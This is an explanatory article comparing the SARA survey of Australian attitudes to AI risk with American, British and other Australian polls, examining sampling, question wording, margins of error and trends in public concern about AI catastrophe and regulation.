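# Ready Research's SARA survey compared with other public opinion polls on AI risk

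## What SARA asked Australians, and what it found

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asks Australians about the dangers of artificial intelligence and what governments should do about them. Ready Research (a group of behavioural scientists) and The University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 adults in early 2024 and 933 people in 2025. The questions cover dangers ranging from job losses to human extinction. Pollsters in the United States, Britain and Australia have asked the public similar questions since 2023, with results that are sometimes close and sometimes very different. Much of the difference comes from whom they asked and how they worded the questions, so interpreting SARA's percentages requires knowing how the survey was designed.

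Ready Research says it aims to help people "find and fix the world's most pressing problems". This currently includes reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery. Its academic arm sits within the University of Queensland under Michael Noetel, an associate professor of psychology, and a separate team does consulting. An early version of the EA Forum's *Ready Research* entry described it as a group of volunteers. Some of its members also study AI risk directly. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorted published lists of AI dangers into a database with 24 subdomains, and three of that team (Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and Noetel) also wrote up SARA.

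The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the 2024 survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the most serious threats to humanity. So the researchers and their funder were already worried about AI. This probably influenced which questions they asked, but it is no reason to doubt the sampling.

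In January 2024 the Australian government published an interim plan for AI that relied on strengthening existing laws, voluntary safety standards and voluntary labels. Mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses were still to be worked out. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, used the survey to argue that the public wanted firmer measures.

### From an online panel to a national figure

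Most online polls draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for payment. SARA's 2024 respondents came from a commercial opt-in panel run by the Online Research Unit. Probability panels, which recruit members at random from the population, are more expensive. One Australian example is Life in Australia, which the federal communications department paid to use for the Social Research Centre's *Wave 109 Survey* (2025) on online age checks.

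Life in Australia recruits its members randomly, which gives it a sounder starting list than an opt-in panel has, but most of the people on that list don't end up taking part. According to the Social Research Centre, 75% to 80% of the panel's members complete a typical survey. The response rate falls to about 4.5% once it also counts the people who declined to join, never filled in a profile or later dropped out.

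Pollsters correct their samples in two stages. They start with quota sampling, where they decide how many people they need of each age, gender and region, and turn away volunteers once a group is full. They then weight the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on whatever the quotas missed.

The margin of error measures only random sampling error. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give an answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the result plus or minus that margin would include the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) gives ±2.2 percentage points for a poll of 2,010 people. The same formula gives about ±2.9 points for SARA's 1,141 respondents in 2024 and ±3.2 for the 933 in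 2025. These figures are best treated as minimums, because the formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel does not provide.

For the 2024 wave, the SARA team went beyond simple weighting and used multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which models answers by demographic group and then combines the groups' estimates in their census proportions. To see the difference, suppose half of a country's adults live in cities and half in rural areas, but a poll of 100 people reaches 90 city-dwellers and only 10 rural people. Of these, 54 city-dwellers (60%) and 9 rural people (90%) say AI worries them.

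- The raw result is 63 out of 100, or 63%, which is mostly a result about cities.
- Weighting gives each half of the country its proper share: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75%. Now ten people carry half of the national figure, and one unusual rural respondent would shift it by five points.
- MRP trusts the small group less. Say the model adds to each group the equivalent of ten more respondents who answer at the overall rate of 63%. The city estimate barely moves, from 60% to 60.3%, while the rural one drops from 90% to 76.5%. Half of each makes 68.4%.

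A real model uses the data to set how strongly each group's estimate is pulled towards the rest. This matters because groups shrink quickly as characteristics are added. Two sexes, six age bands, eight states and territories and four levels of education would make 384 groups, with about three SARA respondents in each.

MRP cannot correct for differences that the census does not record. If people who join survey panels are more or less comfortable with technology than other Australians of the same age, sex and education, that difference will bias the national estimate.

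### The 2024 survey

The University of Queensland collected the answers online between 18 January and 5 February 2024, with quotas for gender, age group and state or territory. The MRP model used 2021 Census data on sex, age, state or territory, and education. The survey took three people about two weeks of full-time work.

Respondents considered 14 possible harms from AI. They were most concerned about AI systems acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked high. AI-assisted surveillance and biased or discriminatory decisions came last. The priorities in the government's interim plan were different, as it dealt mainly with privacy, online safety and disinformation.

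The order is also surprising, because bias and surveillance are happening now, while several of the higher-ranked harms are mostly still in the future. The breadth of the top item may partly explain this. Someone who distrusts a medical chatbot and someone who fears a machine beyond human control can both pick "unsafe and untrustworthy", whereas "bias in decision-making" describes one particular fault. The ranking is better evidence that Australians worry about AI being unsafe in general than that they have a specific catastrophe in mind.

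The team then asked people to choose their top three priorities for the Australian government from a list. "Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. At least one in four people also chose each of the following:

- requiring safety audits of AI models before release
- making AI companies liable for harms
- preventing AI from causing human extinction
- reducing job losses
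- making sure people know when AI produced something they are reading or watching

Because each respondent had three picks, an option can rank first without majority support, and the top option was again the most general one. Even so, Noetel and colleagues report that respondents preferred preventing catastrophe to "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone", which was also an option.

More Australians supported the development of AI (about 4 in 10) than opposed it (3 in 10). They were evenly split on whether AI would be a net good or a net harm, with about 4 in 10 on each side. But large majorities backed a dedicated regulator (86%), a six-month pause in development (two-thirds) and treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority (80%). About a third thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. About 8 in 10 wanted Australia to lead international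 work on governing AI, although the press article by Noetel and colleagues gives the figure as 9 in 10.

People can support a technology only weakly and still want strict rules for it, as many do with nuclear power or new medicines. But the 2024 policy questions left out what people would lose by putting safety first, and one of the researchers acknowledged at the time that including this might have changed the answers. Some questions in the next wave included these trade-offs.

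### The 2025 survey

The team compiled its technical report on the second and most recent wave on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The headline results come from Noetel's article *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). The article repeats none of the 2024 questions, so it cannot show whether opinion has changed.

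| What SARA found in 2025 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% |
| Think regulation already lags behind the technology | 83% |
| Would support a 10-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% |
| Worry that government will regulate AI too little | 74% |
| Worry that government will regulate AI too much | 26% |
| Want government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation | 72% |
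| Trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe | 23% |

Sampling error is too small to change most of these findings. By the formula above, the margin is about 1.5 points on the 94% and 2.8 on the 74%. The form of the question matters more. The 74% and 26% add up to 100% because this was a forced choice, in which respondents had to pick one of the stated alternatives even if they had never thought about AI regulation. The result shows which alternative Australians favour when made to choose, but not how strongly they feel.

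Noetel uses these figures to respond to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which had argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because badly designed rules could slow innovation. He replies that distrust is holding adoption back. When asked what stops people using AI, 57% of respondents named privacy and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it. Nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust.

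This is fair evidence against the view that the public fears red tape. It is weaker as a forecast, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and someone who says an audit would increase their trust in AI may not use it any more than before. The figures also don't address the Commission's concern, which was the cost of bad rules to the companies that build and use AI.

The most original questions in the 2025 wave asked people to make trade-offs. In one, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Because the question gave both risk figures, a respondent could support the delay while believing the real risk is close to zero. The 80% therefore measures how people value safety against time, not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

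Another question asked whether people would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe if AI would solve climate change and add 20 years to human lifespans. Half of the respondents said they would not. The margin of error was about 3 points, so the true share could be slightly above or below half.

The refusal is striking if one counts only years of life. For a person with 40 years left, a 1% chance of dying means losing 0.4 years on average, while the offer would add 20. By this measure the offer would leave that person far ahead, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone. People who refuse may be thinking of future generations, object to anyone gambling with the whole species, or not believe that the benefits would arrive. The result doesn't show which of these motives people had, and the motives would support quite different policies.

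The two trades differ in both risk and reward, so they are not directly comparable. But 80% accepted a trade that meant delay, while only half rejected a much smaller risk when it came with a cure for climate change and two more decades of life. This is some evidence that the 2024 concession was right, and that support for caution depends on how vividly people can picture what they would give up for it.

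### The comparison with flying

Noetel compares the aviation-level safety that 94% expect with what experts believe about AI, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times by AI experts' estimates. The article likens the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. It does not show the calculation, but readers can reconstruct it from the figures given.

An airline passenger faces a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, and about 150 people die each year. These figures are consistent with each other at 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year (150 × 30 million). Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, which would indeed fill five large airliners.

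Expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. To convert a probability into expected deaths per year, one has to assume how many people the catastrophe would kill, multiply by the probability, and divide by the years remaining. An expected 600,000 deaths a year over 75 years comes to 45 million. For a 2% chance to produce that total, the catastrophe would have to kill an average of 2.25 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity. That would be the average if, for example, one in five such catastrophes killed everybody and the rest each killed a tenth of the world's population.

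The result depends heavily on that assumption. The table below shows how many times deadlier than flying AI appears under different death tolls, given a world population of 8 billion.

| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | At a 2% chance by 2100 | At a 12% chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity (800 million) | 1,400 times | 8,500 times |
| 2.25 billion | 4,000 times | 24,000 times |
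| Everyone (8 billion) | 14,000 times | 85,000 times |

Every row uses the same forecasts and aviation deaths, yet the answer varies tenfold within each column. "Thousands of times" is a reasonable summary of what the forecasts imply, but "4,000" is more precise than the inputs justify.

The aviation figure counts people who died over billions of journeys, whereas the AI figure is a set of personal judgements about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record. Noetel gives a range of 2% to 25% among AI researchers and company heads. These judgements can still be useful, since governments often have to act on informed guesses about things without precedent, and a 2% chance of losing billions of people would be intolerable by any standard that aviation regulators use. But the sentence about crashing Dreamliners describes a risk that Australians "currently face",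 and people are not dying at that rate now. The deaths are an average over the rest of the century, and nearly all of them would come from a single disaster that will probably not occur.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports newer expert opinion. It used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds, according to UQ News (2026). Saeri, Graham and Noetel were again among the researchers. The experts judged that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. The Delphi method can reduce the influence of outspoken participants and private interests, but its results are still judgements rather than measured accident rates.

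The public and the forecasters may also have had different things in mind. SARA's respondents said how safe "AI systems" should be, and many of them may have pictured a chatbot or a driverless car, for which an airline's safety record is a natural standard. The forecasters were estimating the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. People can easily demand very safe products when the question mentions no trade-offs, even if they have no view about the risk of catastrophe.

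## SARA beside American surveys with nearly the same questions

Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, surveyed US adults about AI several times in 2023. Its April and June polls included questions very similar to some in SARA, which surveyed Australians in early 2024. Australians gave more worried answers to every one of these questions. American polls from the same year also differ from each other by 10 points or more, so although the simplest explanation is that Australians fear AI more than Americans do, each gap needs checking before it is treated as a national difference.

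*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the first poll, which has 2,444 usable responses from 14 April 2023. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the second, which has 2,407 responses from 2 and 3 June. Both polls used volunteers from Prolific, an opt-in panel. The invitation described only "a survey about current attitudes", so people could not join because AI interested them. Rethink Priorities set no quotas, but it dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, questions that catch people who are not reading. It then used MRP, as SARA did, with a longer list of characteristics that included race, income and political party.

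| Question | SARA, Australia, early 2024 | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the CAIS statement | 80% | 59% (June) |
| Want a regulator like the medicines agency | 86% | 70% (April) |
| Support a pause in AI development | Two-thirds | 51% (April) |
| Think AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | About a third | 22% (April) |
| AI's rank among causes of extinction | Third | Last of five; 4% chose it (April) |
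| Expect more good than harm | About 4 in 10 | 48% (April) |
| Expect more harm than good | About 4 in 10 | 31% (April) |

Random sampling error is too small to explain these gaps. On the CAIS statement, for example, it would account for about 3 points of the 21-point gap. The attention checks and other exclusions also make little difference, since they removed only 3% to 4% of the American respondents.

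The panels could matter more. To check for one possible bias, Elsey and Moss reweighted the April answers by how often people used the internet. The results barely changed, and infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, so an online sample probably doesn't exaggerate American concern. Prolific's volunteers could still differ from the Online Research Unit's in some other way.

SARA also took place seven to nine months after the American polls, and AI was constantly in the news in between. In their May 2023 report on the April poll, Elsey and Moss warned that events and media coverage could still change opinion substantially.

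### The CAIS statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for researchers and industry leaders to sign. It called for preventing human extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". Pollsters soon began asking the public about it.

Rethink Priorities asked each respondent whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. It found that 59% agreed and 58% supported it, while 26% disagreed and 22% opposed it, so the choice of verb hardly mattered. Offering a neutral option might matter more. In the agreement version, 12% of Americans chose that option, and some of them would agree if a survey discouraged neutral answers.

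The table below shows how much this could explain. It first gives the American results without the people who were neutral or unsure. It then gives the highest possible figure, which assumes they would all have said yes if pressed.

| Question | US yes | US no | Yes, among those who took a side | Highest possible yes | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement | 59% | 26% | 69% | 74% | 80% |
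| Regulator | 70% | 21% | 77% | 79% | 86% |
| Pause | 51% | 25% | 67% | 75% | Two-thirds |

Neutral answers could explain the whole gap on the pause, but at most part of the gap on the statement and the regulator. On those two questions, SARA's figure is higher than the American figure would be even if every neutral answer were counted as support.

Other American polls got different results for the statement, though. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) describes as an advocacy group that favours caution, reported that 70% of voters agreed with it. YouGov ran the poll with just over 1,000 respondents, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* (August 2023). The two American polls, taken about two months apart, differed by 11 points, half the gap between Rethink Priorities' result and SARA's, although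 voters are not quite the same population as all adults.

An international survey is a better test because its questions are the same in every country. In one published by the UK government, agreement with the statement ranged from 56% in South Korea to 40% in Germany. That 16-point range is smaller than the 21-point gap between SARA and Rethink Priorities. Nationality could produce a gap of 21 points, but that would be unusually large, and some of the gap probably comes from how the two surveys were run.

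For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new Prolific volunteers to explain their answers to the statement. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count towards more than one.

- 36% said other problems were more important, often naming climate change.
- 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of these people worried about other harms from it.
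- 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet.
- 8.8% said humans would stay in control of AI, and another 8.8% pointed to its benefits.
- 5% thought AI incapable of doing such harm, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness.

Many of the objections were to comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics. One person wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", and others thought it unfair to put AI on the same level as a pandemic. Someone with this view could still want strict regulation of AI, so not all of the 26% who disagreed oppose AI safety.

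In the June poll, Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject the statement, although YouGov had found in April that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. The comments suggest a possible explanation. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Young people may be more afraid of AI and also more afraid of other things, especially climate change. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the sample was small and unweighted and people are not always right about their own reasons.

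### A pause in development

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to stop work on their largest systems for at least six months. On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it, and 18% were unsure.

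That question gave only one side of the argument. A few days later, YouGov tested whether this mattered by randomly giving 1,000 citizens one of three versions. Support for a pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% with a version that added the critics' case. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

The test was too small to establish that. About 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error was about 5 points for each result and more than 7 for the difference between two results. These figures are consistent with the original wording having added 10 points to support. With the wording unchanged, support was 8 points lower than on 3 April. The second poll covered only citizens and asked different questions beforehand, and the letter was no longer fresh news.

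Rethink Priorities asked its version the following week, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition 25%. Elsey and Moss suggest that the more neutral wording explains why support was lower than in YouGov's results, which they put at 58% to 61%. The neutral answer option does not explain the gap well, because the two-sided YouGov question left almost as many people undecided. Among people who took a side, support was 75% on that YouGov question and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll. The different panels may also have contributed.

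AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, listed American results for 2023 that varied much more. 49% supported a "legally enforced" pause, while 80% supported a six-month pause in one YouGov poll. The answers in the YouGov poll add up to 99%, so almost nobody was undecided.

The two-thirds support for a pause in SARA is well inside this American range. Noetel and colleagues describe the Australian proposal as a pause "to allow regulators to catch up", and that reason would have made a pause sound more useful if respondents saw it. This result is therefore poor evidence that Australians are more cautious than Americans. In SARA's 2025 wave, 80% backed a 10-year delay, but that question described a delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, so the figure doesn't show that support has grown.

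### A regulator like the medicines agency

SARA asked about a national AI regulator modelled on the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices in Australia. The American polls used its US equivalent, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% of Americans in favour of an FDA-style agency for AI and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked about it in nearly the same words and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which should have increased support for regulation, so the wording doesn't obviously explain its lower figure. The letter and the publicity around it came between the two polls and may have changed some minds.

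An earlier poll by Harris and MITRE, in November 2022, found that 82% favoured government regulation of AI, but its question did not propose a particular agency. People who favour regulation may not want a new federal agency to write the rules. In the Rethink Priorities poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support the agency, although the parties did not differ on the pause. Some of the gap between 70% support in America and 86% in Australia may therefore reflect attitudes to government more than attitudes to AI.

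The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute reported that voters backed a federal agency by more than 3 to 1, while Tech Newsday put support for federal intervention at 56%. If both figures come from the same question, fewer than 19% were opposed. Monmouth found nearly the same support, at 55%, but more than twice as much opposition.

### Ranking the causes of extinction

The two countries differ most in where people rank AI among the possible causes of human extinction. SARA's respondents put it third, behind nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics and asteroid impacts. In the American poll, AI came last of the five named causes, with 4%. Nuclear war led with 42%, and a pandemic came fourth with 8%.

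Rethink Priorities let people pick only one cause of human extinction, so AI would have scored zero if everybody thought it the second most likely. In April 2023, YouGov had asked people to rate nine causes separately, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The two results are compatible, since someone can consider AI a serious threat and nuclear war a bigger one.

The order also depends on what people are rating. In the same YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth of nine causes, ahead of an asteroid impact, when people rated how concerned they were, and seventh when they rated how likely each cause was. A difference of two places between countries could therefore easily come from different methods, particularly when only a few points separate the lower causes.

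Yet Americans have ranked AI behind pandemics under every method. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 citizens choose up to three causes from a longer list in August 2025. AI got 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), the same four causes that ranked above it in 2023. The 16% can't be compared directly with AI's 4% in 2023, because people could now choose up to three causes.

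So this difference is more convincing than it first looks, and it fits with SARA's higher agreement with the CAIS statement. People who already think AI is more likely than a pandemic to cause extinction have less reason to object to a statement that puts the two side by side.

The Australian figure was also higher, by about 11 points, on the question about the next 50 years. Both surveys used the same period and counted everyone who answered "moderately likely" or higher, so this is one of the closest matches in the comparison. It is reasonable evidence that Australians in early 2024 took the possibility somewhat more seriously than Americans had in April 2023, though the nine months between the surveys could account for part of the gap.

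### How lasting the difference is

The Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll were clearly more optimistic about AI than SARA's Australians. In that poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while the Australians were evenly split. But Monmouth had found only 9% of Americans expecting more good than harm, with 41% expecting more harm and 46% expecting equal amounts. Elsey and Moss could not fully explain why their own figure was so much higher. They suggest that Monmouth's phrase "computers that can think for themselves" may have made people imagine something hostile.

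Later American surveys found much more pessimism. In August 2025, YouGov found that 25% thought the benefits of AI for society outweighed the drawbacks and 36% thought the reverse. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. These questions differ from SARA's, but the answers give reason to doubt that Americans are consistently optimistic about AI.

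The best evidence that Australians really are unusual comes from a 2025 study by Melbourne Business School and the consultancy KPMG, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 49% of Australians accepted the use of AI in society, according to Melbourne Business School, and 62% were worried about it. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reported that Australia ranked among the lowest countries for acceptance and excitement, along with New Zealand and the Netherlands. People can be wary of AI without expecting it to cause extinction, so the study supports the direction of the gaps between SARA and the American surveys more than their size.

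## Repeated polls in Australia, the United States and Britain

When two polls disagree, the gap reflects their different wording and panels as well as any change in opinion. For example, the 15-point gap between Monmouth's and Rethink Priorities' results on an AI agency does not measure how many people changed their minds.

A pollster who repeats a question in the same words, with the same kind of sample, avoids most of this problem. Suppose a panel always overstates worry by 8 points, and real worry rises from 50% to 56%. The poll will show 58% and then 64%, but the 6-point rise will still be correct because both figures contain the same bias.

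Repeated polls still have sampling error. If two results have margins of error of *a* and *b*, the margin on the change between them is √(*a*² + *b*²), so two polls with margins of 3 points can only detect a change larger than about 4.2 points. Respondents can also interpret the same wording differently over time. "AI" probably brought different things to mind before and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

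The statistics site Our World in Data says there is little opinion data on AI that can be compared over many years, and that most surveys are snapshots. SARA's two waves are also snapshots so far.

### Australia

The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, runs the best-sampled of the repeated Australian polls. Its annual poll uses Life in Australia, the panel that recruits members at random, and the Lowy Institute's *2025 Report* (2025) describes a sample of 2,117. The poll tells respondents that the use of AI is becoming more widespread, then asks them to choose between "The potential benefits of AI outweigh the potential risks to society" and the reverse. In 2024, 52% said the risks outweigh the benefits and 45% said the benefits outweigh the risks. By 2026 the split was 64% to 34%, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

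That 12-point rise is too large to be sampling error. The Institute reported a design effect of 1.23 for its 2025 poll, meaning that the sample design and weighting made the variance of its results 23% higher than in a simple random sample. This multiplies the margin of error by √1.23, widening it by 11% to about 2.4 points. If the 2024 and 2026 samples were similar, the margin of error on the change is a little over 3 points. Charles Lyons-Jones, who oversees the poll, reports the same trend across age groups, education levels and incomes.

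The polling company Roy Morgan found a similar shift in surveys by text message. It asks half of its respondents whether they agree that AI "creates more problems than it solves" and gives the other half the reverse statement. This guards against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which inflates the "more problems" figure in one half and deflates it in the other. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reported 57% on the "more problems" side in August 2023, from 1,481 people. Its *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reported 65% in October 2025, from 3,543 people.

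Both polls also asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", with only yes or no as answers. The share answering yes rose from 20% to 25%. The margin of error on that change is about 2.5 points, so the rise is probably real but could be quite small. Unlike the second poll, the first was a joint project with the Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, and included 16- and 17-year-olds. These differences should not matter much, because the wording stayed the same and 16- and 17-year-olds are a small part of the population.

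Most of the change came from younger people. In 2023, 51% of those under 35 thought AI created more problems than it solved, compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. By 2025 the figure was between 62% and 68% in every age group, a rise of at least 11 points among the youngest and at most 4 among the oldest.

The reasons people gave changed too. In 2023 the most common was job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. In 2025 the leading reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), inaccurate answers (19%) and the environmental cost (18%), with job losses fifth at 14%. Several of these are problems people encounter when they use a chatbot. However, Roy Morgan may have sorted the comments differently in the two years, and people still fear for their jobs. The Australian National University's *Most Australians believe life was better 50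 years ago* (2026) found that 30.3% of employed Australians worried in March 2026 that machines or computer programs would replace their jobs, nearly double the share in 2018.

### Why one Australian poll found 64% and another 46%

In January 2026 the Safe AI Campaign also asked Australians whether the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 46% said yes. The campaign wrote in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks are greater, but 46% is not a majority. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, backs the survey. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) presents the result as evidence of growing concern.

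| Poll, 2026 | Risks outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh risks | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Safe AI Campaign | 46% | 33% | 21% |

The two polls found almost the same share of people favouring the benefits. The Safe AI Campaign offered "unsure" as an answer, and the Lowy Institute did not. This would explain the whole gap in the share choosing the risks only if nearly everyone who was unsure would choose the risks when pressed.

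Another question in the Safe AI survey suggests that the unsure group would not divide so unevenly. Respondents chose between strict rules for AI, minimal rules and a balanced approach, and the 53% who chose balance were then asked which way they leaned. Including their answers raised support for strict rules from 36% to 69% and for minimal rules from 5% to 22%, so they favoured strict rules by about two to one. If the unsure group split the same way on risks and benefits, the campaign's 46% would become 60%.

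This is a rough guide, because being unsure is not the same as wanting balance. But it suggests that the missing option accounts for about 14 of the 18 points. The remaining 4 are only slightly more than sampling error could produce. Differences between the samples may explain some of them, as the Safe AI survey was an online poll with quotas. People in that survey who used AI were much more positive (34% chose the risks and 49% the benefits).

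The campaign's figure for risks was also 46% in August 2025, so it did not change in five months. But support for strict rules rose from 28% to 36% over the same period, although that option included the words "even if it slows innovation".

### The United States

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table combines those who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned.

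| When YouGov asked | Concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

On 3 April 2023 YouGov asked about extinction by AI straight after a question about a pause, which mentioned "profound risks". Critics suspected that this had frightened people into saying they were concerned. So YouGov ran a second poll a few days later that moved the pause question to the end, asked about eight other causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. The effects of these changes could have cancelled out, but the order of the questions was probably not the main reason for the high figure.

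Concern was still 43% when YouGov asked in November 2023. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) found that it had returned to 43% by June. Each of these later polls had about 1,100 respondents, so both the fall and the recovery are larger than sampling error. The trend an article reports depends on its starting date, because concern in June 2025 was 7 points higher than in December 2024, the same as in November 2023, and slightly lower than in April 2023.

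Americans' general view of AI worsened faster than their fear of extinction grew. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

By September 2026, Americans had also begun to split politically on the question about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in the new poll. Polls include far fewer liberals than people overall, but even if each had only 250, the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points, less than half of the 19-point rise.

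YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the same pattern that month with a different question. Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In April 2023 the parties had not differed on pausing AI development. The presidency changed hands between the two polls, and people often adopt the views of politicians they support. This may have made AI another issue that divides the parties, though these polls cannot test that explanation.

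The Pew Research Center runs the longest American series, using a probability panel. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June 2026.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
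|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

The national figure jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and has stayed within two points of 52% since then. Over the same period, however, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Expected job losses may partly explain the rise among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

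### Britain

The best British trend comes from the Office for National Statistics, the government's statistics agency. ONS (2026) surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over in June 2026, from households chosen at random among those that had taken part in its earlier surveys. Its question had more answer options than the Lowy Institute's. Of those surveyed, 38% saw more risks than benefits, 13% saw more benefits than risks, 43% saw an equal amount of each and 5% did not know.

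The share seeing more risks had been 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024, so it rose by 13 points in less than two years. "Don't know" answers fell by only 5 points over the same period, so at least 8 of those 13 points must have come from people who would previously have given a more favourable answer.

The ONS reads respondents a definition of AI before asking its questions. Between 2024 and 2026, it added self-driving vehicles to the examples in that definition, which could make AI sound more dangerous. But opinion also worsened after August 2025, while the definition stayed the same. On a second question, the share of Britons who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 20% that month to 27% in June 2026.

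The older British figures now understate public concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in mid-2024 and found that 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. They compared this with 28% of the British public in a 2023 ONS survey. The public figure has since risen by 10 points, and the researchers' views may also have changed.

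British polls on AI as a threat to humanity are harder to combine into a trend. YouGov (2023) reports that when Britons were asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% picked robots or AI in 2016, and the share was 10 points higher in 2023. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI "could eventually pose a threat to humanity". This is a much weaker claim than saying AI will end the human race, and respondents could worry about it without ranking AI above war or disease.

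In Britain, NatCen (2025) found broadly similar support for regulating AI across the political spectrum. People on the right saw more benefits in speed and accuracy, while people on the left cared more about fairness. NatCen, which runs the long-running British Social Attitudes survey, worked on the study with researchers from the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes.

### The warnings of September 2026

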